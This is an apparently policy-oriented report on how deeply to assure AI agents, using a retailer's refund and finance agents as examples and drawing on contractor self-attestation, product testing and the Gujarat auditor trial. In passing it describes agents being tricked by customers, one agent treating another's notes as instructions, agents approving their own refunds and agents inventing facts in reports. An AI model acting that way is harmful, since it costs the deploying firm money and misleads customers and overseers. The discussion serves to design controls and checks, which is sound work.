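value per action × actions per hour × hours until somebody stops it

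Suppose the refund agent can pay £50 on each order, the payment tool can process 200 refunds an hour, and nobody looks at the account for 12 hours overnight. The agent could lose up to £50 × 200 × 12 = £120,000 in that time. A daily limit of £2,000 would cap the loss at £2,000, or £4,000 if the limit resets at midnight.

An engineer might need an hour to add a daily limit on the payments a bank's agent can make, and that would protect the bank more than a week of testing whether the agent can be tricked. Proportionate assurance gives organisations a reason to restrict their agents, because an agent with less power needs less checking. But the limit should reduce the checking required only after somebody has confirmed that the payment tool enforces it.

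The formula leaves out harm that is hard to price, such as a customer who can't pay the rent because the agent wrongly refused a refund. It also works badly for rare, large actions. The finance agent can misdirect a large payment by changing just one supplier's bank details, so its speed hardly matters.

AIUC opposes universal numerical thresholds. It says a firm should consider an outside assessment when it lacks the skill, independence or access to check the system itself, when the agent has substantial autonomy or authority, when the deployment affects critical operations, customers or markets, or when many firms depend on the same supplier. Laws, supervisors and business partners can also call for one. Most agents that deal with the public would meet at least one of these conditions, and AIUC would benefit from this because it certifies agents.

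### Controls that nothing can replace

Proportionate assurance can turn into a points system, in which good documentation makes up for a missing safeguard. Certavixx Technologies wants a short list of faults that strengths elsewhere cannot offset: unrestricted access to customers' money, unlimited use of tools, no tamper-proof record of actions, and an untested emergency stop.

Hsu and colleagues include a similar idea in their scheme. Each profile has "floors", conditions the agent must meet whatever its average score. For an agent that investigates possible financial crime, one floor is that it must not invent facts in its reports. If the agent fails to meet that floor, the organisation can't issue the profile, even if the agent handles 99% of cases well.

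This strictness is right for an agent that can spend money. Six months of perfect refunds would not help if the agent started paying a fraudster and nobody could switch it off. But the list should depend on what the system can do. A tamper-proof record of every action would add little for a drafting assistant that takes no actions. Other controls can also reasonably compensate for some weaknesses. For instance, the Financial Stability Board accepts them where a model's decisions are hard to explain, and a hard limit in the payment tool makes it less important to know why the agent approved a particular refund.

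### Singapore: checking each action

Hsu and colleagues separate actions from autonomy much as Singapore's IMDA does in its framework for agentic AI. In July 2026, the country's financial regulator, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, worked with industry partners to publish SAFR, a model that applies proportionate checks to single actions. As Hsu and colleagues describe it, software checks an agent's identity, its authority, the institution's controls and the risk thresholds before an action goes ahead, and keeps a tamper-evident log. With controls like these, a £34 refund could go straight through while an £80 refund waited for a person.

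Such checks reduce the number of dangerous actions, but outsiders still need reason to believe the software works. *AI assurance emerges as the operational backbone of AI governance* (Galvez, 2026) reports that speakers at a summit in Singapore in May, including Lee Wan Sie of the AI Verify Foundation, argued for accredited outside assurance that could continuously evaluate agents in use. For the retailer, the most useful thing to check would be the software that approves or blocks each payment, since every refund passes through it.

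### How deeply to check the retailer's three systems

The last row of this table is a judgement, because no published rule converts a profile into a depth of checking. The loss figures for the refund agent come from the example above, and the finance agent's figure assumes that the retailer's largest supplier receives £180,000 a month.

| | Drafting assistant | Refund agent | Finance agent |
|---|---|---|---|
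| Autonomy tier | T0 or T1 | T3 | T2 if staff properly review every payment, otherwise T3 or T4 |
| Most serious action | Draft for a person (A3) | Move funds (A9) | Move funds (A9) |
| Possible loss before anyone notices | The cost of a bad draft that somebody uses | £120,000 in a night, or up to £4,000 with a daily limit | £180,000 from one changed bank account |
| Can someone undo it? | Yes, until somebody uses the draft | Rarely, once the customer has the money | Only if the bank can recover the payment |
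| Depth of checking | Self-declaration | Independent assessment if there is a daily limit, technical audit if not | Technical audit before it handles real payments |

The depth of checking is easiest to decide for the drafting assistant. Hsu and colleagues use drafting tools as examples of both T0 and T1, so its classification is debatable, but the depth is the same either way. An outside check would become worthwhile if somebody connected the assistant to the company's email.

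The refund agent is harder to classify. It pays small refunds without approval, as a T4 agent would, and asks staff about larger ones, as a T3 agent would. T3 seems the better label for the whole system because a person takes over when the agent reaches its limit. For the refunds themselves, A9 fits better than "bounded transactions" (A8), with the £50 cap listed as a control. The team's examples of A8 are actions that someone can partly undo, such as blocking a card, and a refund is harder to recover. A retailer might prefer A8 because the refunds are small and capped, and because it sounds less serious.

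If the refund agent has a daily limit, it would be enough for the assessor to spend two or three days reviewing the agent's records and to watch the retailer's engineer test whether the agent can approve its own refunds. Under a strict definition, this could count as a small technical audit.

Others could reasonably choose a different depth. A bank might want a full technical audit because the refund agent talks to strangers, some of whom will try to cheat it. The retailer might rather risk £4,000 than pay an assessor every year. That would be reasonable if money were the only concern, but customers also need the agent to pass on their larger claims, and they have no say in how much risk the retailer accepts.

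The finance agent shows a weakness in the action classes. The retailer should treat a change to a supplier's bank details as part of moving money, because if nobody notices the change, the next routine payment goes to the wrong account. Yet bank details are an internal record, so changing them would seem to belong in A5, alongside updates to a customer's file, which the team labels reversible. Hsu and colleagues warn that several agents together can carry out a serious action that none could carry out alone. One agent and an ordinary monthly payment run can combine in the same way.

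The retailer could also reduce the finance agent's authority. An independent assessment might be enough if the agent could only prepare payments, and an employee changed suppliers' bank details after phoning each supplier to confirm them. The approval log would have to show that employees actually review payments rather than approve them with one click.

The three systems may not be separate. If the finance agent treats the refund agent's notes as instructions, the retailer would need to profile the two together, and the pair would need a technical audit.

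All these judgements depend on facts that the retailer supplies, and the retailer saves money if its systems look harmless. Hsu and colleagues recognise this incentive to classify agents favourably. They propose requiring evidence for each classification and treating unsupported claims as unprofiled, but they have not yet tested whether this is enough. As a simple extra safeguard, an outsider could check the list of accounts, keys and tools for all three systems, even if they check nothing else. This might take an hour or two, and it would catch a drafting assistant that somebody had connected to the customer mailing list in the summer.

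## How often organisations describe their own controls wrongly

The less often organisations describe their controls wrongly, the more an outsider can rely on the retailer's own account of its systems. Nobody seems to have counted how often this happens with AI. The best record comes from American defence contractors, who have scored their own cybersecurity for years. The US Department of Defense has sometimes sent people to check those scores.

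### 110 requirements and one score

About 200,000 companies supply the US defence department, according to *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office. Many keep sensitive but unclassified government information on their own computers. These companies must meet 110 security requirements, such as scanning for vulnerabilities and asking for more than a password at login.

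Each company scores itself. A company that meets every requirement gets 110, and the lowest possible score is −203. An unmet requirement lowers the score by nearly three points on average. A company must file its score before it wins a contract, and the score can be up to three years old.

The Department of Defense (2024) explains in its final rule that it had mostly relied on companies' own statements. In 2019 it announced the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) programme to replace this "self-attestation". Under CMMC, the depth of checking depends on how sensitive the information is.

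| Level | Information the company holds | Requirements | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary contract information that is not for the public | 15 | The company, every year |
| 2 | Sensitive unclassified information | 110 | The company, every three years, or an accredited outside assessor if the information is defence-related |
| 3 | The most critical unclassified information | 134 | Government assessors, every three years, after an outside assessor has certified the company at Level 2 |

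Companies at every level must also affirm each year that they still comply. The department suspended the move to compulsory outside assessments in July 2026, so it still relies heavily on self-reported scores.

### What government assessors found

The department's own assessors check some contractors against the 110 requirements. In mid-2022 John Ellis, an official at the agency that runs these checks, said that only 25% of about 300 assessed companies met all 110. Yet he described many of the scores that companies had filed as "very, very, very high", according to Federal News Network's *CMMC early adopter program to further spur vendor cyber actions*.

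The assessors chose these companies according to the importance of their work, current threats and requests from the department's leaders, so the sample was not random. By the time of the 2024 rule, the assessors had checked 357 organisations, including the department's major contractors. Big contractors can afford security teams, so including them would make the results look better than average, while including companies that somebody was already worried about would make the results look worse. It is hard to say which effect is larger.

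The department's inspector general, an internal watchdog, found similar problems in five audits covering 29 contractors, summarised in *Common Cybersecurity Weaknesses Related to the Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information* (2023). In four of the audits, auditors found contractors that did not enforce strong passwords or a second login step. In four, they found contractors that had not identified or fixed vulnerabilities promptly. In all five, the department's contracting officials had no process for verifying that contractors complied with the requirements the auditors examined.

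These audits can't provide an error rate either. For the 2019 audit that prompted CMMC, DoD OIG picked 26 of 12,075 contractors without random sampling and examined the security controls at nine of them.

LOGZONE, a logistics company in Alabama with two Navy contracts, has one of the largest known gaps between a declared and an assessed score. It gave itself a perfect 110 in October 2021. Government assessors examined its controls in February 2024 and scored it at −170 (Crowell & Moring, *Logged Out*, 2026).

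### Where the 75% figure comes from

Companies that sell compliance services have repeated a more precise claim. HCRS (2023), a consultancy, wrote that 75% of contractors that said they met all the requirements "were shown to be in error". It cited FutureFeed, a software vendor.

FutureFeed gave a different account. In June 2022, Leidy's *DoD Adds Scrutiny to Contractor Cybersecurity Programs* reported that 75% of the companies with scores on file had given themselves a perfect score, and that assessors had found multiple deficiencies at about 75% of the companies they audited. The article gives no source for either figure, but the second is close to what Ellis said at about the same time.

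Ellis said that about 75% of the assessed companies missed at least one requirement. He did not say that 75% of scores were wrong, and the figure is unconfirmed as an error rate. A company that missed ten requirements and reported all ten would count towards the 75%, even though its score was accurate.

If both of Leidy's figures described the same companies, with 75% claiming a perfect score and 75% falling short, at least 50% must have done both. At least two thirds of the perfect scores would then be false.

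But Leidy's first number is doubtful. In an annual survey of contractors, the average self-reported score for 2022 was −25. If three quarters of those companies had reported 110, the average would still have been about +32 even if all the others had reported −203. The survey may have reached weaker companies, companies may have been franker with researchers than with the government, or the claim about perfect scores may be wrong.

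### Higher scores and less confidence

Merrill Research conducts that survey for CyberSheath, which sells compliance services to defence contractors and so benefits if they worry about their scores. The 2026 edition covered 302 contractors. MeriTalk (2026) reports that the average score rose from 33 to 51 in a year. Among contractors with a score on file, the share who were extremely or very confident in its accuracy fell from 89% to 65% over the same year, having been 94% in 2024.

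In Infosecurity Magazine's *US Defense Contractors Admit Their Rising CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* (2026), the chief executive of Merrill Research called this the year's most striking finding. Nobody checked the scores, so the finding does not show that they became less accurate. The average score in 2024 was −12, and a company can easily be confident that it is doing badly, whereas a high score includes more claims that somebody could dispute. When contractors answered the survey in May, they also expected compulsory outside assessments from November 2026, which may have led some of them to reread their self-assessments.

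The survey's results on outside assessments are more useful. Of the contractors that had had one, 63% said they passed at the first attempt, so more than a third presumably did not. Nearly all had outside help preparing. Luckenbaugh (2025), in *Industry Plagued by CMMC 'False Starts'*, also reported that many contractors were struggling to pass even a preliminary assessment. Companies evidently find it hard to judge their own readiness, even when they know an assessment is coming.

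Some contractors declare compliance without completing the paperwork. In an earlier edition of the survey, 81% reported complying on the basis of a self-assessment, but only 36% had filed a score, according to ExecutiveGov. At least 45% therefore claimed compliance without having filed a score.

### Toasters, safety equipment and car seats

Manufacturers of household goods make similar declarations. For many electrical products sold in the EU, they can declare that the product meets safety law and add the CE mark without an outside check. In 2022 the TIC Council, an association of testing and certification companies, bought 120 such products and sent them to an independent laboratory. BMTA's *Consumer Goods in the EU* reports that the products came from seven countries.

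The laboratory found that 85 of the 120 (71%) broke at least one requirement. In 28 cases (23%) the fault could injure somebody or damage property, according to *15% increase in unsafe CE-marked products on the EU market since 2017* (2023) by Intertek, a testing company that took part in the study. The 23% is alarming for toasters and space heaters, but the study included no certified products for comparison, so it can't show that certification, which the association's members sell, would have prevented the faults.

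The British Safety Industry Federation (BSIF), a trade body, tested protective equipment from suppliers on its own register and from suppliers outside it. HSM's *82% of non-member PPE failed 2025 BSIF tests* (2026) reports that 88 products came from unregistered suppliers. BSIF's *Combatting Substandard PPE* (2026) reports that 82% of these failed, including 43% that failed on performance. The other failures involved only documents or markings. Among products from registered suppliers, 96% passed.

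That is a very large gap, but BSIF compared registered suppliers with unregistered ones, not certified products with self-declared ones. BSIF also runs the register. If it bought products it already suspected, the gap would be exaggerated.

Public authorities have also found faults in products that need outside approval, such as child car seats. In the European Commission's *EU testing child car seats reveals multiple failures* (2026), inspectors classified six seats as a serious risk, one as a high risk and two as a medium risk. Approval evidently does not guarantee that every seat on sale is safe.

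The US workplace safety regulator, OSHA (2010), considered accepting manufacturers' declarations in place of tests by independent laboratories. It refused, partly because the evidence it had received did not support the change. Better evidence would come from buying declared and certified versions of the same product at random and testing both in the same way, which none of these studies did.

### Lies, misunderstandings and drift

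A false declaration may be a lie, a misunderstanding or out of date. The retailer's head of customer service might know that the refund agent has no limit and sign the declaration anyway. They might believe that the £50 cap applies to each order when the payment tool applies it to each refund. Or they might have been right on 1 December and wrong on 10 December because an engineer had lifted the cap to clear a backlog.

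Some contractors probably lie. ComplexDiscovery's *The DOJ's Cyber FCA Playbook Is Working as Enforcement Triples* describes one that waited nearly a year, and received a federal subpoena, before it corrected its cybersecurity score. In a different field, Crowell & Moring's *OIG Audit Finds Nearly $900 Million in SDVOSB Set-Aside Contracts* (2020) reports that auditors checked 29 companies that had certified themselves as owned by disabled veterans, a status that gives access to reserved contracts, and concluded that 16 had misrepresented their status. Confusion is a less likely explanation here, because a company is more likely to know who owns it than to know the details of its encryption.

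Organisations can easily make honest mistakes about encryption. *Defense Industrial Base Cybersecurity Assessment Center (DIBCAC)*, by two government assessors (Henderson and Spence, 2022), lists the ten requirements that contractors most often failed to meet. The first is to use encryption formally validated under a US government standard. A company might encrypt everything with good software that lacks this validation, and honestly but wrongly report that it meets the requirement. In the 2026 survey, 40% of contractors rated the difficulty of understanding the rules at eight or more out of ten.

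Confidence is little help in spotting these mistakes. Another survey, by the security vendor Kiteworks, tested contractors on the July suspension, and 48% did not know that they still had to assess themselves. Contractors who felt "very confident" that they understood the suspension scored an average of 2.48 out of 4, the same as those who felt only "somewhat confident", MeriTalk reports.

Several other items on the assessors' list are recurring tasks, such as reviewing logs, scanning for vulnerabilities and rehearsing the response to an attack. A company can do all of them in the month it completes the form and then stop, yet its score may remain on file for three years.

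LOGZONE's two scores were 28 months apart, so deteriorating controls could explain part of the difference. But a 280-point difference on a 313-point scale is hard to explain by neglect alone. The government alleged that LOGZONE knew it did not comply. The case ended in a settlement with no finding of liability, according to the Department of Justice's *Alabama Defense Contractor Agrees to Pay $507,144 to Resolve False Claims Act*.

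None of these sources shows how many errors have each cause, which matters because the remedies differ. A large fine may deter someone from lying, but it does less for someone who believes what they are signing. A precise question, or an hour with an outsider who knows the subject, could clear up many misunderstandings. Drift requires an expiry date or software that monitors the settings. A technical auditor who asks the refund agent for £60 would catch a false claim whatever its cause, but only if the claim was false on the day of the test.

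### How large a penalty has to be

The following numbers are invented. Suppose a company gains £40,000 by declaring controls that it has not built, and has a 5% chance of being caught. If it cares only about money, it will lie unless the expected penalty is larger than the gain:

0.05 × penalty > £40,000, so penalty > £800,000

In general, the penalty has to exceed the gain divided by the chance of detection. "Penalty" here means everything the company loses by getting caught, including repayments, legal fees and lost customers.

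Courts often set penalties as a multiple of the harm, so deterrence depends heavily on the chance of detection. A penalty of three times the gain deters a calculating liar only when the chance of detection is above one in three, and a penalty of twice the gain only when it is above one in two.

LOGZONE agreed to pay $507,144, twice the $253,572 that counted as restitution. Arnold & Porter's *Not So Perfect* (2026) notes that a company found liable at trial typically faces three times the damages. Restitution may differ from what LOGZONE gained, but if the two were similar, a company that expected the same settlement would lose money on average by misrepresenting its controls only if its chance of being caught were better than even.

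A court can also impose a penalty of up to $27,018 (in 2023) for each false claim. The settlement covers 47 months, and a company that sent one false invoice a month over that time could owe almost $1.3 million on top of the damages.

The real chance of detection may be far below 5%. Leidy estimated that 80,000 companies handle the department's sensitive information. If so, the 357 organisations that government assessors had checked by 2024 were about 0.45% of the total. With that chance of detection, the penalty would have to be about £9 million to deter a lie worth £40,000. Whistleblowers raise the chance of detection, and many people are honest without making this calculation.

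A declaration is cheap for the company that signs it partly because somebody else has to pay to detect the false ones. Telles and Taidi (2018), in *IFIA comments on the “Draft Conformity Assessment Considerations for Federal Agencies”*, cite an OSHA estimate that policing manufacturers' declarations would cost the agency about $360 million a year. Running its scheme for independent laboratories cost it about $1 million. However, they were writing for the testing industry, and the comparison leaves out what manufacturers pay the laboratories.

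### How much a declaration tells the reader

In a second invented example, 60 of 100 companies comply, and all 60 declare that they do. Of the 40 that don't comply, 30 make the same declaration. This means 60 of the 90 declarations are true, so a declaration raises the reader's confidence that a company complies from 60% to only 67%.

If *c* is the share of companies that comply and *f* is the false-pass rate, meaning the share of non-compliant companies that pass anyway, the reader's confidence after a pass is

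*c* / (*c* + (1 − *c*) × *f*)

The table shows the result for different false-pass rates. Its last column uses the 25% of assessed contractors that met all 110 requirements.

| False-pass rate | Confidence if 60% comply | Confidence if 25% comply |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (everybody passes) | 60% | 25% |
| 75% | 67% | 31% |
| 50% | 75% | 40% |
| 25% | 86% | 57% |
| 10% | 94% | 77% |
| 5% | 97% | 87% |

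An imperfect outside check can therefore still be useful. If an assessor passes one in ten of the companies that don't comply, a pass raises confidence that a company complies from 60% to 94%. If the assessor also wrongly fails 5% of the companies that do comply, the figure is still 93%. But where few companies comply, a pass from even a good assessor leaves a lot of doubt.

In this example, the ten companies that made no declaration are all non-compliant. A bank that asks all its customers for a declaration might therefore learn more from those that refuse than from those that sign.

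### The threat of a lawsuit

Defenders of self-declaration can reply that the threat of a lawsuit lowers the false-pass rate without an assessor visiting every company. If half of the 30 false declarers stayed silent for fear of being sued, 60 of the remaining 75 declarations would be true. That would raise confidence in each declaration to 80%, even for companies that nobody had checked.

Their best evidence is the False Claims Act, under which the US government can recover money from anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for payment. The Act's definition of "knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth, so a director can't escape liability by choosing not to check. Private citizens, including employees, can also sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of what it recovers. This helps detect false claims because employees often know which controls are documented but not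 followed.

Settlements and judgments under the False Claims Act came to more than $6.8 billion in the year to September 2025, and whistleblowers filed a record 1,297 lawsuits, according to the Department of Justice's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B*. Covington's *Justice Department Announces Record-Breaking False Claims Act Recoveries for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) reports that cybersecurity cases brought in more than $52 million, triple the previous year's total. The defence contractor MORSECORP agreed to pay $4.6 million. In Defense and Munitions' *$4.6M warning shot* (2026), a contracts lawyer says the company failed to comply for years and then scored itself inaccurately.

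These settlements show that false declarations can be expensive, but not that other companies became more truthful. There were only nine cybersecurity settlements that year, among tens of thousands of contractors. A rise in settlements could come from better enforcement or more lying. To measure deterrence, the government would have to check randomly chosen scores before and after a change in enforcement.

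LOGZONE's case also suggests that liability works best alongside outside checks. It apparently began with the government assessors' score, and no whistleblower was involved.

The retailer would face a weaker legal threat. Its bank could sue over a false statement, but British law has no general equivalent of the American whistleblower lawsuit. A customer who is wrongly refused an £80 refund is unlikely to sue over a declaration they have never seen.

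### How far the findings apply to AI

The contractors' record is a good reason to doubt unchecked declarations when a contract depends on them, but it does not provide an error rate for AI. One of the inspector general's five audits concerned military AI and led to 14 recommendations on cybersecurity weaknesses. That audit covered only two contractors, and it assessed how they protected data rather than how AI systems behaved.

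A single claim about an AI system may be more reliable than the 25% figure implies, because that figure counts only companies that met all 110 requirements. If companies met each requirement 98.75% of the time and failures were independent, only about 25% would meet all of them. In practice failures cluster, since a company with weak passwords probably neglects its logs too. The retailer's refund cap is a single control, which an engineer can test in a few minutes.

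Other differences make AI declarations less reliable. The contractors had a fixed list of published requirements, and many still found it hard to understand. A company that declares its AI monitoring "adequate" has much more room for honest error. An AI deployment can also change without anyone at the company touching it, for instance when the vendor replaces the model. And if a limit depends on the model following an instruction, the signer can't confirm from the settings that the limit holds.

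The incentives also differ. A defence contractor's score can decide whether it wins work. The retailer has little reason to lie on a voluntary form, but also little reason to check its answers. If banks and insurers start to require AI declarations, the retailer's incentives will become more like the contractor's.

An insurer that collected such declarations could estimate the error rate fairly cheaply by choosing 100 refund agents at random and asking an engineer to test one declared limit on each. The estimate would be accurate to within about 10 percentage points.

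## Whether assessors paid by the organisation can be independent

In most outside checks of a retailer's refund agents, the retailer chooses the assessor, pays the fee and often decides which systems the assessor will examine. An assessor who finds too many problems may not get next year's work. By contrast, an insurer that pays for its own tests wants accurate results, because it loses money when the agents fail.

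An assessor can be lenient without lying. Someone reviewing records might start from the list of approvals instead of the list of payments, and miss refunds that nobody approved. A technical auditor might try 30 polite requests when 300 devious ones were needed. Both could describe their work accurately and still give the retailer a clean result it didn't deserve, so a more thorough type of assessment doesn't remove the problem.

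Defenders of letting organisations pay their assessors reply that assessors depend on their reputations. If a firm passes several systems that then fail badly, banks will stop accepting its reports. But this only works if banks can find out which firms are lenient, and they may never hear about a fault that nobody has exploited.

### The Gujarat trial

The best evidence comes from a two-year randomised trial of factory pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Since 1996, the state had required highly polluting plants to hire private auditors, who measured emissions in three seasons each year and reported to the regulator.

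Auditors needed relevant degrees and had to renew their certification every two years. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its certification. Despite these rules, plants paid about $480 for an audit, while the researchers estimated that a proper one cost about $800 at a typical textile plant, so some auditors were evidently skipping measurements.

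The trial covered all 473 eligible plants in two regions. The researchers randomly selected about half of them and changed four things:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, which covered the work and left a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings. The auditors knew the odds of such a "back-check" but not which readings the colleges would repeat.
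- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned about $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700.

The other plants kept hiring their own auditors. Late in the trial, the colleges also repeated readings at some of these plants, without warning the auditors that this might happen.

At the plants that chose their own auditors, the auditors reported almost 85% of readings within the legal limit, while the colleges found 56%. The gap was wider for dust from boilers, with auditors reporting 93% of readings within the limit and the colleges finding 41%. Auditors also placed 73% of the dust readings in a narrow band just under the limit, where a plant complies and attracts little attention, but the colleges found only 19% in that band.

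Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%, from 29 in every 100 readings to about 5. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully at the plants they had been assigned. This suggests that the incentives mattered more than the auditors' character.

These averages also give a rough false-pass rate, assuming that auditors never failed a reading that was within the limit. Auditors chosen by the plants passed about 65% of the readings that were over the limit, while assigned auditors passed about 14%. A pass therefore raised the probability that a reading was within the limit from 56% to only 66% at plants that chose their auditors, and from 62% to 92% at plants with assigned auditors.

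The plants with assigned auditors also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary) lower than at the other plants. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues explain that the regulator kept its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, mainly for plants far above the limit, so those slightly above it had less to fear. The size of the reduction is uncertain because a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group affect it. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the reduction shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

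The researchers tested the four changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. Accuracy pay and back-checks may each have helped, since reported pollution jumped at the assigned plants when accuracy pay began, and auditors in the comparison group reported more accurately after a recent back-check on one of their clients. Neither result comes from random assignment. The trial also lasted only two years, and the colleges might have started to collude with the auditors if it had run longer.

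The researchers tentatively put the costs at $1,300 per plant and the benefits at $7,300, and call these figures far from definitive.

### Which parts would work for AI

Duflo and colleagues believe that every market for third-party audits has the same conflict of interest, but they warn that their results may not apply to other sectors. Here is how each part of the trial might work for AI deployments:

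| Part of the trial | A version for AI | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | A bank or regulator draws the assessor from a list of qualified firms | A company can leave a voluntary scheme if it dislikes the draw |
| Central payment | Companies pay into a fund, and the fund pays the assessors | A fee that suits a drafting assistant would be far too low for a finance agent |
| Back-checks | A second tester repeats a fifth of the tests a few days later | The vendor may have changed the model in between |
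| Pay for accuracy | Assessors earn more if their findings match the second tester's | Two honest testers may disagree about whether monitoring is "adequate" |

Random assignment would need some adjustment, because an assessor has to learn how a deployment works before testing it, and changing firms every year would waste that effort. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for financial auditors, who face the same problem with a client's books.

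Back-checks are the easiest part to copy, provided that the claim is precise. Gujarat's auditors and the colleges measured the same pollutants with the same technology. Two testers can do much the same with the refund cap by checking whether the payment tool releases £80 without approval, but they can't do this with a claim that the retailer "manages AI responsibly".

Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal for another kind of check, in which someone secretly changes the thing under audit and sees whether the auditor reports the change. Software makes this possible. With the retailer's permission, an engineer could copy the refund agent, raise the copy's limit from £50 to £500 and send it to an assessor. An assessor who reported that the £50 cap worked would have failed, and nobody would have to repeat the whole audit to find out. However, an assessor who catches the planted limit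 might still miss a forgotten payment account.

The calculation for false declarations also applies to lenient assessors. Suppose an assessor can keep a client worth £15,000 a year by overlooking a fault, and that a back-check would always reveal it. If second testers check 20% of the work, the assessor has to lose more than £15,000 / 0.20 = £75,000 for leniency not to pay. Losing the right to assess anybody would cost most firms more than that. If second testers check only 2%, the figure rises to £750,000, which is a year's income from 50 such clients. (The fees are invented.)

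The regulator is the hardest part of the Gujarat trial to copy. In the year before the trial, it had disconnected the utilities of about 10% of the plants at least once, so owners had good reason to care what an honest auditor wrote. No authority routinely switches off refund agents after a bad audit. Even with such a regulator, about 30% of the plants in the trial filed no audit report in a typical year, and AI companies could avoid a voluntary scheme more easily.

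### Who checks the people who approve assessors

Governments often try to guarantee the quality of assessors by having a recognised body approve them. In CMMC, the American cybersecurity programme for defence contractors, a non-profit called the Cyber AB authorises the firms that assess contractors. Its contract costs the government nothing, and the firms pay it application and activation fees, so the approver is also paid by the organisations it judges.

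The U.S. Department of Defense Inspector General's *Audit of the DoD’s Process for Authorizing Third-Party Organizations* (2025) examined the files of 11 of the 48 firms authorised by September 2023. A firm had to meet 12 requirements. The inspector general found that officials had properly checked ten of them, and found these gaps in the other two:

- For two firms, the Cyber AB had no signed agreement and code of conduct on file. The code tells firms to avoid conflicts of interest. The Cyber AB's chief executive said the documents might have gone missing during a move to a new computer system.
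- For four firms, it had not verified that the person in charge of quality control was certified. The chief executive did not think that person needed technical skills.
- For all 11 firms, it had not adequately verified that the required specialists worked there. If a firm said that a specialist was on its staff, the Cyber AB asked for a business email address and checked that it matched the firm's usual format. The address might still work after the specialist had left.

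Firms must also pass a government assessment of their own cybersecurity. The inspector general's team watched three of these assessments and concluded that two of the firms should have failed because they had not fully met a rule on disabling unused accounts. The agency in charge agreed about one firm and disputed the finding on the other.

The department had no process of its own for checking the authorisations. It planned to rely on the Cyber AB's compliance with ISO/IEC 17011, the international standard for accreditation bodies, although the Cyber AB did not have to comply until December 2026 at the earliest. Officials partly agreed with the findings and said every firm would need a new authorisation before starting assessments under the revised programme. When the report came out in January 2025, five of its ten recommendations were still unresolved.

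The sample was not random, and the U.S. Department of Defense Inspector General did not examine whether any firm had passed a contractor that should have failed. The audit is therefore evidence that the firms were approved carelessly, not that their assessments were dishonest. It still matters for AI because buyers who see "accredited" will rarely ask how the accreditor checked.

### Certifying people, processes or firms

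The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) compares three ways to improve the quality of AI assurance and notes that each has limits.

Professional certification would show that an individual assessor has the right skills, but it depends on training and qualifications that the field still has to develop. The government thinks it may be too early for a regulated profession.

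The government could instead encourage certification of the processes that assessors use, such as a particular method of testing for bias. This would make audits more consistent. But certification can be slow and expensive, many assessors tailor their work to each client, and methods are still changing. People might also wrongly take a certificate as a sign that experts agree on a method.

Accreditation would cover whole firms. UKAS, the national accreditation body, was already piloting it for firms that certify AI management systems. The government judged that too few standards existed for accreditation to make much difference soon.

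The UK government chose to start with professional certification, and in June 2026 it launched a consortium to prepare for it. The group has one year to write a voluntary code of ethics, describe the skills assessors need and list the information they need from clients, according to BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI*. AI auditing is the likely starting point for a later certification scheme, according to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026).

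None of the three options changes who chooses or pays the assessor. The roadmap lists quality, skills, access to information and innovation as barriers to a trusted market, but not the assessor's dependence on the client. Many auditors in Gujarat reported false readings even though they already had degrees, certificates and a rule against cheating.

The consortium's list of information could help with independence, though. Today an assessor who asks for the payment tool's change log may look like a nuisance. If the log is on a published list of what every assessor needs, the retailer can't avoid the request by hiring someone less demanding, or at least readers of the report will see that the log was missing.

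Several members of the consortium have a commercial or professional interest in the result. BCS, a professional body for IT workers, leads it, and its chief executive hopes the new profession will hold "world-class registrations and certifications". BCS's *Government launches roadmap to trusted third party AI assurance* says the roadmap reflects its members' long-standing recommendations. BSI sells AI audits, and UKAS accredits certifiers. The trade association techUK leads the industry advisory group, which represents companies that build, buy and deploy AI. These organisations know the subject well, but none has an obvious reason to propose that clients stop choosing their assessors. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body that is also a member, may be better placed to raise the idea.

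### Changing who chooses and who pays

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, collect fees from companies that develop AI models and opt in, and assign an auditor to each audit. This would copy how auditors were assigned and centrally paid in Gujarat.

The opt-in is a weakness because companies with the most to hide have the least reason to join, unless customers or the law make membership valuable. The federation also argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have left federal agencies more exposed to partisan influence, so it wants private auditors to do the technical work. But a federal clearinghouse could face the same influence when it decides which auditors to accredit and where to send them.

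Brundage and colleagues list other ways to fund auditors of frontier developers: insurers, a fund run by a regulator, business customers in high-stakes sectors, a levy on the industry, or a mixture. They think payment by insurers or regulators deserves particular attention, because an insurer needs an accurate view of the risk. Insurers that also certify AI agents have mixed incentives, since a lenient certificate brings in a fee now but may lead to an expensive claim later. AIUC, where two of the paper's co-authors work, is one such insurer.

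The team doesn't recommend any one model, because there is little evidence on how well the alternatives work. Some evidence comes from credit ratings, where Duflo and colleagues cite a study of companies rated by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by companies seemed to have more business at stake.

Money is only one source of pressure on assessors. Brundage and colleagues point out that evaluators of frontier models need the developer's cooperation to get access to the next model, so even an evaluator funded by a charity might soften its criticism. This problem should be smaller for assessors of organisations that use AI, because an assessor who upsets one retailer can work for thousands of others, whereas only a handful of companies build frontier models.

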